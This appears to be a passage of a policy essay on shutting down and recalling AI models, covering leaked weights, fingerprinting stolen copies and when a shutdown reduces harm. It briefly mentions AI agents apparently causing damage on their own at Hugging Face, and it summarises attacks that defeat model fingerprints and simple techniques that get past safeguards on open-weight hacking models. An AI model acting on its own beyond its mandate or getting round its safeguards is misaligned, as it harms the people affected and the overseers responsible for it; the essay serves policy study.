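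The sponsors respond to concerns about what gets shut off by saying that the response is graduated. Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes this as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do", and compares the power to food and product recalls and to the iPhone's remote erase function. The recall comparison is reasonable, though recall agencies normally tell the public what is wrong with the product. The iPhone comparison is weaker because the phone's owner is the one who erases it.

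A graduated order might have helped in June. The department could have required Anthropic to block the reported technique, or to turn off the model's cybersecurity functions, while leaving the rest of Fable 5 running for everyone. The administration says it had asked for a repair and Anthropic refused. A formal order for that repair would have tested whether the company was being stubborn, with far less disruption to its customers.

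Judicial review is the bill's most valuable safeguard. Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the rules that let companies challenge an agency in court, but the bill expressly allows an appeal. A company that petitioned the Secretary and heard nothing for five days could be in court in about a week. But it would have to obey the order in the meantime, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. The other safeguard supporters cite, reports to Congress, could expose a pattern of abuse but would come too late to help a company already losing customers.

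Even a perfectly drafted bill would leave a gap unless Congress also dealt with export law. A government that couldn't show a covered incident could still send another letter like Lutnick's. Opponents worried about abuse might therefore do better to demand that the bill's process replace the export-law process for hosted models than to defeat the bill.

### The internet kill switch of 2010

Congress debated similar powers in 2010, when Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill to let the president declare a cyber emergency and order the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telephone networks, to take protective measures. Opponents called the bill an "internet kill switch", and the name stuck. Civil liberties groups feared that a president could use the powers to cut off communications.

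The sponsors answered much as Lieu does now. They said the measures had to be the least disruptive feasible and would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed them. They also pointed out that the president already had a broader and vaguer wartime power over wire communications, and said their bill would limit it.

In January 2011 the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to disconnect the country during mass protests, and they largely complied within hours. After that, few people would listen to the argument that the American bill was more limited. The sponsors rewrote it to state that no official could shut down the internet, but it never passed.

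The comparison partly supports the critics. Egypt's government could act quickly because a few companies controlled most of the country's connections, and a few companies also control the most widely used AI models. But the harm from abuse would be smaller with AI, at least for now, because someone who loses one model can usually switch to another, while Egyptians who lost their connection lost nearly every means of communicating online at once. That difference will shrink if hospitals and government offices come to depend on a single model, or if an order covers several models.

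The defeat of the 2010 bill should also worry the critics, because it left the old wartime power in place without the expiry date and other limits that the senators had proposed. If the AI Kill Switch Act fails in the same way, export letters will remain the quickest way for the US government to shut down a model. An automatic expiry would be worth adopting in any case. If an order lapsed after 30 days unless the Secretary gave fresh reasons, it would be harder for officials to keep a model off by doing nothing.

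### When a duty to recall becomes a ban on publishing

Defenders of open-weight models fear that a recall law could amount to a ban on publishing them. A company that has published a model can't make other people delete their copies. If the law punishes the company for copies that stay in use after a recall, every release carries a liability that the company cannot limit, and its lawyers will advise against publishing any models.

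The federal bill doesn't make clear whether a company must be able to stop published copies of its model as well as its own. If it must, a covered company that had published its weights would be permanently in violation, and the bill sets its fines by the day. Congress could remove this risk by limiting the duty to copies that the developer controls, as California's legislature did in SB 1047.

Open-weight supporters also see the June order as support for their position. A business that ran an open model on its own servers kept working on June 12, because neither Lutnick nor a developer could switch that model off. For a company outside the United States, this protection may matter more than access to the most capable model. A rule that discouraged publishing model weights would leave such a company with fewer alternatives to hosted services that a foreign government can suspend without warning.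 However, running an open model independently gives criminals the same protection.

Legislators can reduce the conflict by requiring developers to attempt a recall rather than guarantee its result. The EU AI Act takes a similar approach, defining a recall as a measure that *aims* to get copies back or disable them. A law could require the developer to take down the file, notify hosting sites and known licensees, publish a warning, and offer a safer version if there is one. The developer could do all of this within days and know that it had complied. Many copies would survive, but a stricter duty would only punish the developer without retrieving them.

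If published copies instead carried no duties at all, a developer could reduce its obligations by giving up control of its model, which is a strange thing for a safety law to reward. In practice, few companies would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid warning its users. A modest duty to make an effort would remove even that small incentive.

Some people want to stop developers from publishing the most dangerous models because nobody can recall them. That may be sensible for a model that can help design a pathogen. But legislators should then pass an explicit ban that defines which models it covers, so that developers know before release whether it applies to them. A recall duty that nobody can meet would first deter cautious developers, including those whose models pose little danger.

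## How copies have spread, and whether they can be found

How hard a recall would be depends on how many copies exist and who could run them, and both depend on the size of the file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A connection of one gigabit per second, which many offices and some homes have, can transfer that file in about 2.2 hours.

| Bytes per weight | File size | Time to copy at 1 gigabit per second | Eight-GPU servers needed to run it |
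|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 2 |
| 1 | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 1, with half its memory free |

The figures in the last column are for NVIDIA's H200, a GPU with 141 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough to hold a one-terabyte model with 128 gigabytes left for the text the model is processing. Storing the weights less precisely, known as quantisation, makes the file smaller but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

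Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Meta used up to 16,000 GPUs, equivalent to 2,000 eight-GPU servers, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights. One eight-GPU server can run the finished model.

Copies can multiply quickly if people want to share them. If everyone who has the file sends it to one new person every 2.2 hours, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten rounds, or 22 hours. File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent can be faster, because each downloader passes on pieces of the file before receiving the rest. A thief who wants to keep a model secret won't share it, but within a day of a public leak a developer could have a thousand copies to find.

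### LLaMA and the takedown notices

Meta released its LLaMA language models in February 2023 to researchers it approved case by case. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* traces the leak to a member of the forum 4chan who posted a torrent file, and calls it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

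Meta also started sending takedown requests. Its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated March 20, asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl. Meta's agent said that most of the repository's forks, copies made by other users, infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. One letter can therefore remove hundreds of copies from a cooperative site. But llama-dl was a tool for downloading LLaMA, and the weights were stored elsewhere, so removing it made the model harder to find for people who didn't know where to look. BitTorrent has no central host that could act on such a notice, because users' own computers supply the file.

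In June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that LLaMA was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". They asked what Meta had done to track the model's distribution, modification and use, and requested copies of any takedown notices. They also asked how many researchers had received the weights. A search for the source of the leak would naturally have started with those researchers.

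The senators mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and soon taken down because it gave wrong and troubling answers. The researchers could switch off their own demonstration but not the chatbots that other people built from the leaked LLaMA file.

LLaMA's weights are still easy to get. Hugging Face's *llama-7b*, an undated page for an unofficial copy of the smallest LLaMA model, shows 193,615 downloads in the previous month. The copy is meant only for people to whom Meta has granted access. The page also lists 590 adapters, small files that change how the model behaves when loaded alongside it. The download figure overstates the number of users, because one machine can download the same file many times, but it suggests that the model was not successfully recalled. Meta may have stopped trying, since it had little reason to pursue copies of the old model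 after it released the next version, Llama 2, for commercial use in July 2023.

### Mistral's leaked model

Around January 28, 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, hobbyists began to suspect that the model came from Mistral, a French developer, because the upload page gave the same prompt format as Mistral's models and the model did unusually well on common tests.

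Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. A watermark is a hidden mark that can identify a model or a particular customer's copy. Mensch did not explain how this one worked or whether it helped identify the customer.

Mistral doesn't seem to have attempted a recall. Mensch suggested on the upload page that Miqu Dev "might consider attribution", and The Decoder reported that the company appeared to have no plans to get the model removed. About a year later, the *miqu-1-70b* page on Hugging Face still listed three versions of the file, from 25.5 to 48.8 gigabytes, and Mensch's suggestion was the most recent change to the page. Someone else had meanwhile converted the leaked file back to a more precise format, which made it easier to fine-tune.

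Mistral had good reasons to be relaxed about the leak. The model was old, the company had trained it from Meta's Llama 2, and the leak drew attention to how good Mistral's work was. The case provides little evidence about what Mistral could have achieved by asking Hugging Face to delete the files on the first day, when there might have been few other copies.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the archivists

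A developer can also withdraw a model that it published on purpose. The New York company Runway hosted a widely used copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, on Hugging Face. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, an index of online images that developers had used to train such generators, contained links to child sexual abuse images. David Thiel, who wrote the report, later called on developers to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce such material.

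Runway removed its copy on August 29, 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that it did so days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked the company why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of old research models.

Within about nine days of Runway removing Stable Diffusion v1.5 from Hugging Face, a community account had put the model back on the site. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* lists that account's copy as last updated on September 7, 2024, and shows a figure of 2.36 million, apparently its download count. Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* points to another copy and describes it as identical to Runway's file. Its uploader gives technical reasons for preserving the model, such as testing old software. The uploaders weren't hiding, and Hugging Face could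 have removed their copies as easily as Runway removed its own.

Advance notice of a removal can spread copies further, because it tells people which files to save while they can still download them. In May 2025 Civitai, another model-sharing site, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban image models designed to imitate real people. It gave uploaders a short time before removal. 404 Media found that users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, and that more than 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face. A developer planning to withdraw a dangerous model should therefore contact the main hosting sites privately and ask them to act at the same time, before announcing the withdrawal publicly.

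### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The model weights for DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, were already public when the Italian data protection authority (the Garante) acted against the hosted service. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered the two companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through the service. The order took effect as soon as the companies received it. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

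D'Ottavio notes in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* that on the day of the Garante's order, the DeepSeek app was no longer in Italian app stores, but people could still reach the website. The order did not cover the model's weights, which anyone could still download. Techdirt points out that other companies could host the model, and that businesses could run it themselves to keep sensitive data behind their own firewalls.

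The Garante was worried about what happened to the data that Italians typed into the chatbot. A copy on a server in Milan sends nothing to DeepSeek, so the order's failure to reach such copies mattered little by the regulator's own standard. But if officials had acted because the model could help someone build a weapon, the same order would have stopped ordinary users while the weapon builder could still download the model for free.

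### Thefts in 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to a confirmed theft of weights since then happened at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that attackers had used internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. On November 9 it added that the attackers had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Incomplete models" could mean half-trained derivatives or partial files, and which it was would affect whether anyone could run them.

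Attackers got in again that month through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they ran an unauthorised workload there on October 24. Investigators attributed the first intrusion to a well-known criminal group that was after money. Nearly five weeks passed between the discovery of that intrusion and the announcement about the models, more than enough time to copy a file. Fireworks had outside investigators and had told the police, so indifference doesn't explain the delay.

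Other incidents gave outsiders access to a model but, as far as anyone has reported, not a copy of it. According to reports in April, people had got unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They could use the model, but nobody reported that they had taken its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned about another kind of copying, distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's outputs. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) says the agencies accused six Chinese companies of large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A distilled model has its own weights, so the American developers have no copy of their own weights to recall.

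### What the known cases leave out

Nearly all the leaked or withdrawn models were weak by today's standards, or their developers had already shared them widely. No developer or government had a strong reason to pursue every copy. Meta sent takedown notices, Mistral's chief executive left a comment, and Runway deleted its own page. These cases show that copies survive a half-hearted effort to remove them. If the FBI told hosting sites that a file could help someone make a pathogen, the sites would probably cooperate much more and fewer hobbyists would risk archiving it.

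The models were also small. The leaked Mistral files fit on a cheap memory stick, and an enthusiast could run the smallest model at home. A stolen model with a trillion weights might spread more slowly, because few people have the hardware to run it.

The opposite bias is more serious. The LLaMA and miqu leaks are widely known because the leakers posted the files publicly. A theft in which the files stay private leaves no such trace, so these cases provide very little evidence of how often thefts happen.

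### Counting lawful copies

Companies that use open-weight models can be hard to count even when they have nothing to hide. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. Its first finding is that American businesses already use these models widely, but "much of that use is hard to track". The investigators got some of their details from briefings by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor.

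*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports a warning from the committees' chairmen that if these models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay billions to replace it.

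The models will be harder to remove than radio masts in one way, because they are harder to find. A carrier has an invoice for a mast and can send someone to look at it, but an engineer can download a model for free, leaving no purchase record. A derivative may also reach the customer through several companies. Before the October breaches, for example, Notion used open-weight models in its workplace software, Fireworks ran them, and Fireworks rented some of its machines from a cloud provider. A Notion user would have had no easy way to know this.

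Once someone has found a model, replacing it is usually much easier than replacing a radio mast. Fireworks notified Notion of the problem on November 2, and by November 10 Notion had stopped serving open-weight models through Fireworks, according to Greig. Notion had to switch off one feature while it investigated. The work could take months for companies that have fine-tuned a model heavily or built it into devices. But the chairmen's comparison seems too pessimistic about how much work each company would face, even if they are right that making the list will take a long time.

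### Recognising a model from its file

Investigators who obtain a suspect file have a good chance of identifying it. The simplest check is to compare its hash with the original file's, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so a thief can defeat the check in minutes. Hashes can also differ even when nobody is trying to evade the check. The Stable Diffusion archive offers both an exact copy of Runway's file and a version in a more compact number format, which produces nearly the same pictures but has a different hash.

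A better method compares the weights themselves. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they learned from the same data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a derivative's weights still closely resemble its parent's. Researchers call this resemblance a fingerprint.

Sally Zhu and colleagues turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Each layer of a model contains many internal units, and their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves the answers unchanged. If two models are unrelated, their units should match no better in the original order than after a random shuffle. The test measures the similarity s₀ in the original order, shuffles one model's units T times, and measures the similarity s₁, s₂ and so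 on after each shuffle. It then calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffles with similarity at least s₀) / (1 + T).

If none of 999 shuffles is as similar as the original order, p is 0.001. Unrelated models would give a result that extreme only about once in a thousand comparisons. Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

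A thief who knows about this test can shuffle the units before passing the file on. The researchers therefore developed another version that first matches the corresponding units in the two models. It still worked when they retrained individual layers from scratch, though it doesn't give an exact error rate. It could also identify which parts of one model had come from another.

Such a test would suit the House committees' problem well. A company that had lost track of where its model came from could run the test itself, since the original weights are public. For a stolen model, the developer or a laboratory it trusts would have to run the test, because nobody else should have the original weights.

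### Recognising a model from its answers

Someone who sells access to a stolen model will not hand over the file, but investigators can buy access and question the model. One way to identify it is to ask questions that models tend to answer differently and have a trained program classify the answers. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese report in *LLMmap* (2024) that eight questions were enough to tell 42 versions of language models apart with more than 95 percent accuracy.

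A search across the internet needs a much lower error rate. Suppose a developer checks 2,000 services and one of them runs its stolen model. If the check mistakes 1 percent of the others for the stolen model, it produces about 20 false leads along with the real one. Asking the flagged services more questions would eliminate some of the false leads. Distilled models might remain, because their makers trained them to answer like the original. A developer that relied on answers alone could therefore accuse a company of stealing weights when the company had only copied outputs.

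Another approach compares whole distributions of answers. A language model usually generates text partly at random, so a single reply is weak evidence of which model produced it. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collected several replies to each of a set of prompts and tested whether they could have come from the reference model. With about ten replies per prompt and a 5 percent chance of wrongly calling identical models different, the test detected a typical alteration 77 percent of the time. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed in distribution from those of the weights Meta had published.

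The test was designed to catch services that quietly substitute a cheaper version of a model, which is nearly the opposite of identifying a stolen copy. A stolen model that someone had fine-tuned or quantised would look different from the original, so an investigator might miss it. The result for the 11 services is also a warning, because even ordinary companies that openly offered a named model often served something that behaved differently from the original.

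A developer can make copies of its model easier to recognize by planting a fingerprint in advance. To do this, it trains the model to give an odd, fixed reply to a secret question. If the reply is a random string of ten letters, an unrelated model has almost no chance of producing it. Using a different question for each customer's copy would also show whose copy had leaked. But each test may reveal the question to the person running the copy, who can then block it.

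Thieves can also remove or suppress these fingerprints without knowing the questions. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery et al., 2025) describes attacks on ten recent schemes. The attacks completely bypassed the identity check in all ten, and the models remained useful to ordinary users. The good detection rates in most papers therefore apply to people who copy a model carelessly or don't expect anyone to check, and are a poor guide to how well the schemes would detect copies made by a thief who knows the research.

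### A copy that nobody else can query

All of these tests require either the model file or a way to query the model. Investigators have neither if a group runs a stolen model in its own building and lets no one else use it, so they have to find the machine by other means, however accurate the best fingerprint is.

Electricity use is unlikely to reveal a running copy. A server with eight H200s draws at most about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Network traffic won't reveal much either, because text questions and answers take up very little data. The one-terabyte transfer that brought the model in is more conspicuous, but it happens only once, and many companies move larger backups every night.

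A rented server leaves a record with the cloud provider, but the provider probably can't tell whose model is running on it. An eight-GPU server costs about $770 a day, assuming $4 per GPU per hour, and recent fraud cases suggest that providers and customers miss much larger charges. In what Google's security researchers call LLMjacking, criminals take over a company's cloud account and use or resell its access to AI models. Greig reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals that reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut the criminals off. A thief who ran a stolen model on a rented server and paid on time would give nobody a reason to complain.

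Investigators may have more success watching what the thief does with the model. Traces of an attack can lead them to a machine but may not identify the model behind the attack, as Hugging Face's staff found in July 2026.

The remaining ways to find a copy are ordinary detective work and espionage. A thief may try to sell the file, demand a ransom from the developer or boast to a friend, and an informant or an intercepted message may then give the police an address. If the police seize a readable disk, they can quickly confirm that it holds the stolen model by comparing its contents with the original weights. Intelligence agencies may be the only ones able to find a copy taken by a foreign state, but they might not tell the developer, because a warning could expose their source.

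## Whether a shutdown helps while others keep the model

Investigators may never find a stolen copy, and nobody can collect every downloaded copy of a published model. The developer can shut down its own hosted service, which stops misuse of that service. But the shutdown also takes the model away from hospitals, software companies and security teams that were using it to protect themselves, while people with outside copies keep theirs. Simple arithmetic can help show whether total harm would rise or fall.

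### A break-even point

Let H be the harm that people do through the hosted service, and let O be the harm that outside copies would do if nobody opposed them. Defenders use the hosted model to prevent some of O, and d is the share they prevent. While the service stays open, the total harm is

H + O(1 − d).

After a shutdown, H is gone, but so is the defenders' help, and the total is O. A shutdown therefore reduces harm only if

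H > dO.

Suppose, for illustration, that H is 10 and O is 30, in any unit. If defenders prevent 20 percent of the outside harm, a shutdown lowers total harm from 34 to 30. If they prevent half of it, a shutdown raises total harm from 25 to 30. A shutdown makes no difference to the total when d, the share they prevent, equals H/O, which is one third here.

A developer can also close the service to the public but keep it open to approved defenders. The last column below covers this option, assuming it removes 90 percent of H and preserves 90 percent of the defenders' benefit.

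| Share of outside harm prevented (d) | Service stays open | Full shutdown | Approved defenders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34 | 30 | 25.6 |
| 1/3 | 30 | 30 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 17.5 |

Restricting access is the best option in every row because the example assumes that vetting works well. If vetting let through half the misuse and excluded enough honest defenders to leave only 40 percent of their benefit, the total in the first row would be 32.6, which is worse than a full shutdown.

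Attackers may also switch to another model. If half of the harm done through the hosted service moved elsewhere, a shutdown would prevent 5 units of harm instead of 10, and the break-even value of d would fall to one sixth. Defenders can switch too, as Hugging Face's staff did in July 2026 when hosted models refused to help them. If only defenders switched, and they could prevent 30 percent of the outside harm with a substitute, compared with 50 percent with the hosted model, a shutdown would lower total harm from 25 to 21. So d should count only the additional share of outside harm that defenders can prevent by using the hosted model instead of their next best tool.

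If the developer published the weights, defenders' next best tool after a shutdown may be a published copy, which they can lawfully run. If someone stole the weights, a law-abiding hospital can't use them, so a full shutdown leaves only the thief with the model.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

H covers harm that people do with the hosted model, but the model might also do damage on its own, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A shutdown would stop that damage too. If the damage came to another 8 in the example, shutting down would be better unless defenders prevented more than 60 percent of the outside harm.

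Most customers use a model for work that has nothing to do with security, and the formula leaves out what they would lose. If their loss were counted as 6, a shutdown would be justified only when d was below about 13 percent. People will disagree about how to weigh a programmer's lost week against a small chance of an attack on a hospital.

A shutdown hurts defenders most in the early months, when they are still finding flaws, because the repairs they have already made keep working without the model. Two options can also have the same expected harm even when one has a higher, though still small, chance of causing a catastrophe. A government might reasonably choose the other, accepting more ordinary fraud in exchange for a lower risk of a pandemic.

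Officials wouldn't know any of these quantities precisely. The formula still shows what they would need to find out, and they can decide without precise figures when H is clearly much larger or smaller than dO.

### When recalling some of the copies is enough

Authorities can also try to reduce O by recovering or disabling copies. How much a partial recall achieves depends on the kind of harm. Some harm grows with computing power. For example, a gang that uses a model to write scam messages can send roughly ten times as many with ten times the hardware, so closing the accounts that supply 90 percent of its computing capacity removes about 90 percent of the harm until the gang rents more.

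In the example, that partial recall would cut O from 30 to 3. With d at 0.5, shutting down the hosted service originally raised the total from 25 to 30. After the partial recall, a shutdown would lower the total from 11.5 to 3, because defenders would have much less outside harm left to prevent. A government that can disable most outside capacity therefore has a stronger reason to shut down the developer's copies as well.

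Other harm needs only one capable holder. If any holder could and would use the model to make a pathogen, a recall must reach all of them. If investigators have a 90 percent chance of reaching each holder, independently of the others, their chance of reaching every holder is 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) when there are 10 and 0.5 percent when there are 50. To have a 50 percent chance of reaching all 50, they would need to succeed about 98.6 percent of the time with each one.

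Those figures are too pessimistic if one action, such as a cloud company closing accounts, reaches many holders at once. They also assume that every holder is dangerous. If only one of the 50 would attack, and that person is no harder to reach than the rest, a recall has a 90 percent chance of stopping the attack. But someone planning an attack is probably the hardest to reach.

Hacking falls between these two cases. Finding flaws in thousands of programs takes a lot of computing. But a single flaw in a popular program can expose millions of people, and a group that has lost nine tenths of its machines may still be able to find such a flaw.

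### What attackers gain from models they run themselves

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how cheap such an attack has become. They and their colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The developers of the Firefox browser publish code fixes shortly before users receive them, and during this "patch gap" an attacker can study a fix and work out the flaw.

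The team gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours for each attempt. For all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, it built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, after the team had spent more than $100,000 on research and preparation. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser also cost about $100,000 and failed.

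Safeguards did little to stop the testers. Ament and colleagues met no refusals, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the UK's AI Security Institute also reports, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A simulated attack on a company network cost an estimated $46 per attempt with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, compared with about $85 for the older Anthropic models in the comparison.

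Hosted models can be much harder to misuse than copies outside the developer's control. Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 tasks in a cybersecurity test at the first prompt for ordinary users, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). A determined attacker may do better than that test suggests, but if the safeguards mostly hold, H is small and a shutdown prevents little misuse. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that AI agents running out of any developer's sight could help criminals with many parts of their business, from breaking into a network to spreading through it.

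It is much less clear how much harm outside copies have done. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Dream found attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. A month after GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had seen very little public evidence of change, so he judged that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become open-weight in April.

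By late October, disclosures of serious flaws, including one in the programming language PHP, had come so quickly that people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) admits that these made him nervous about his earlier view, though he largely keeps to it. He points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox attack, for example, works only if people visit the attacker's page.

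### What defenders gain from restricted access

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give selected organisations Mythos Preview before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model. By October, The Hacker News had reported a much larger total from Anthropic of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July.

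A discovery prevents harm only after somebody repairs the flaw and users install the repair. This process has been slow in open-source software, where maintainers are often volunteers. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to send reports more slowly. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the repairs to users.

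VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that little had improved by November. Anthropic's public record of its open-source work listed 37,966 findings, only 217 of them marked as fixed. In two months it had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner weren't vulnerabilities. Checking such reports takes time that maintainers could spend on repairs.

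VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, undercounts fixes. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares its count with Anthropic's dashboard, which shows 629 findings that maintainers have patched, including some where they never replied to the report. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, so they had patched about one in eight. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired quietly in their own products. *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) shows how many such repairs there could be, though the total doesn't show how many of the flaws AI found.

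VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that it could attribute to Anthropic, and takes this as evidence that the danger is exaggerated. The low number could equally mean that developers repaired the flaws before attackers found them, as the project intends. Nobody can work out d from these numbers without knowing what attackers would have done otherwise.

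They do suggest that d varies a lot. It is probably high for a company like Mozilla, which has staff to fix its own code and can send updates to users within days, and much lower for a volunteer project with a long queue of reports. It may be lowest for slow-moving organisations such as hospitals. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week.

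Repairs can help attackers for a short time, as the Firefox tests showed. When a defender uses the hosted model to find a flaw and publishes the repair, the repair protects people who update at once, but it also gives attackers a clue to the flaw that remains in everyone else's software.

Losing one hosted model also matters less if others are nearly as good. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without advanced models like Mythos. The publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 helped businesses patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, according to Anthropic's May update. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws. If defenders could switch to one of these models within a day, shutting down a single hosted model would disrupt their work only modestly. An order covering every leading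 hosted model would disrupt it far more.

To keep serving defenders, a developer needs a way to tell them apart from attackers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, as The Hacker News describes it, has three levels. The first supports defensive work such as incident response, the second adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and the third, for a small number of verified organisations, has the fewest safeguards. In the test of 50 tasks, safeguards blocked 46 at the first level and none at the second, where Opus 5.5 completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. A criminal approved at the second level would therefore have nearly everything an outside copy offers, at least for this kind of work, although Anthropic could still monitor the account and close it.

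### How long an outside copy matters

A stolen model is worth most to an attacker when nothing similar is freely available. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3's lag at 6 to 7 months in October.

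The newest measurement is similar. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) finds that an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, whose weights became public in November, performs about as well on three simulated networks as Anthropic's model from June, about five months earlier.

Other tests give different gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. These lags are measured from a model's release, so someone who steals a model before then would have a longer lead than any of these figures.

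Suppose a thief steals a hacking model on the day of its release, the developer discovers the theft after three months, and investigators need another month to find the copy. If an equally good open-weight model appears five months after the theft, finding the copy shortens the thief's advantage from five months to four. Detecting the theft earlier would help far more than searching more thoroughly afterward.

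Falling costs also give the same abilities to people who don't have a stolen copy. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. The cost of running a stolen model falls far more slowly than 13-fold a year, because much of the decline presumably comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing.

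Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. An attacker who can't afford to run a stolen frontier model might therefore be able to run a comparable one at home by the following year.

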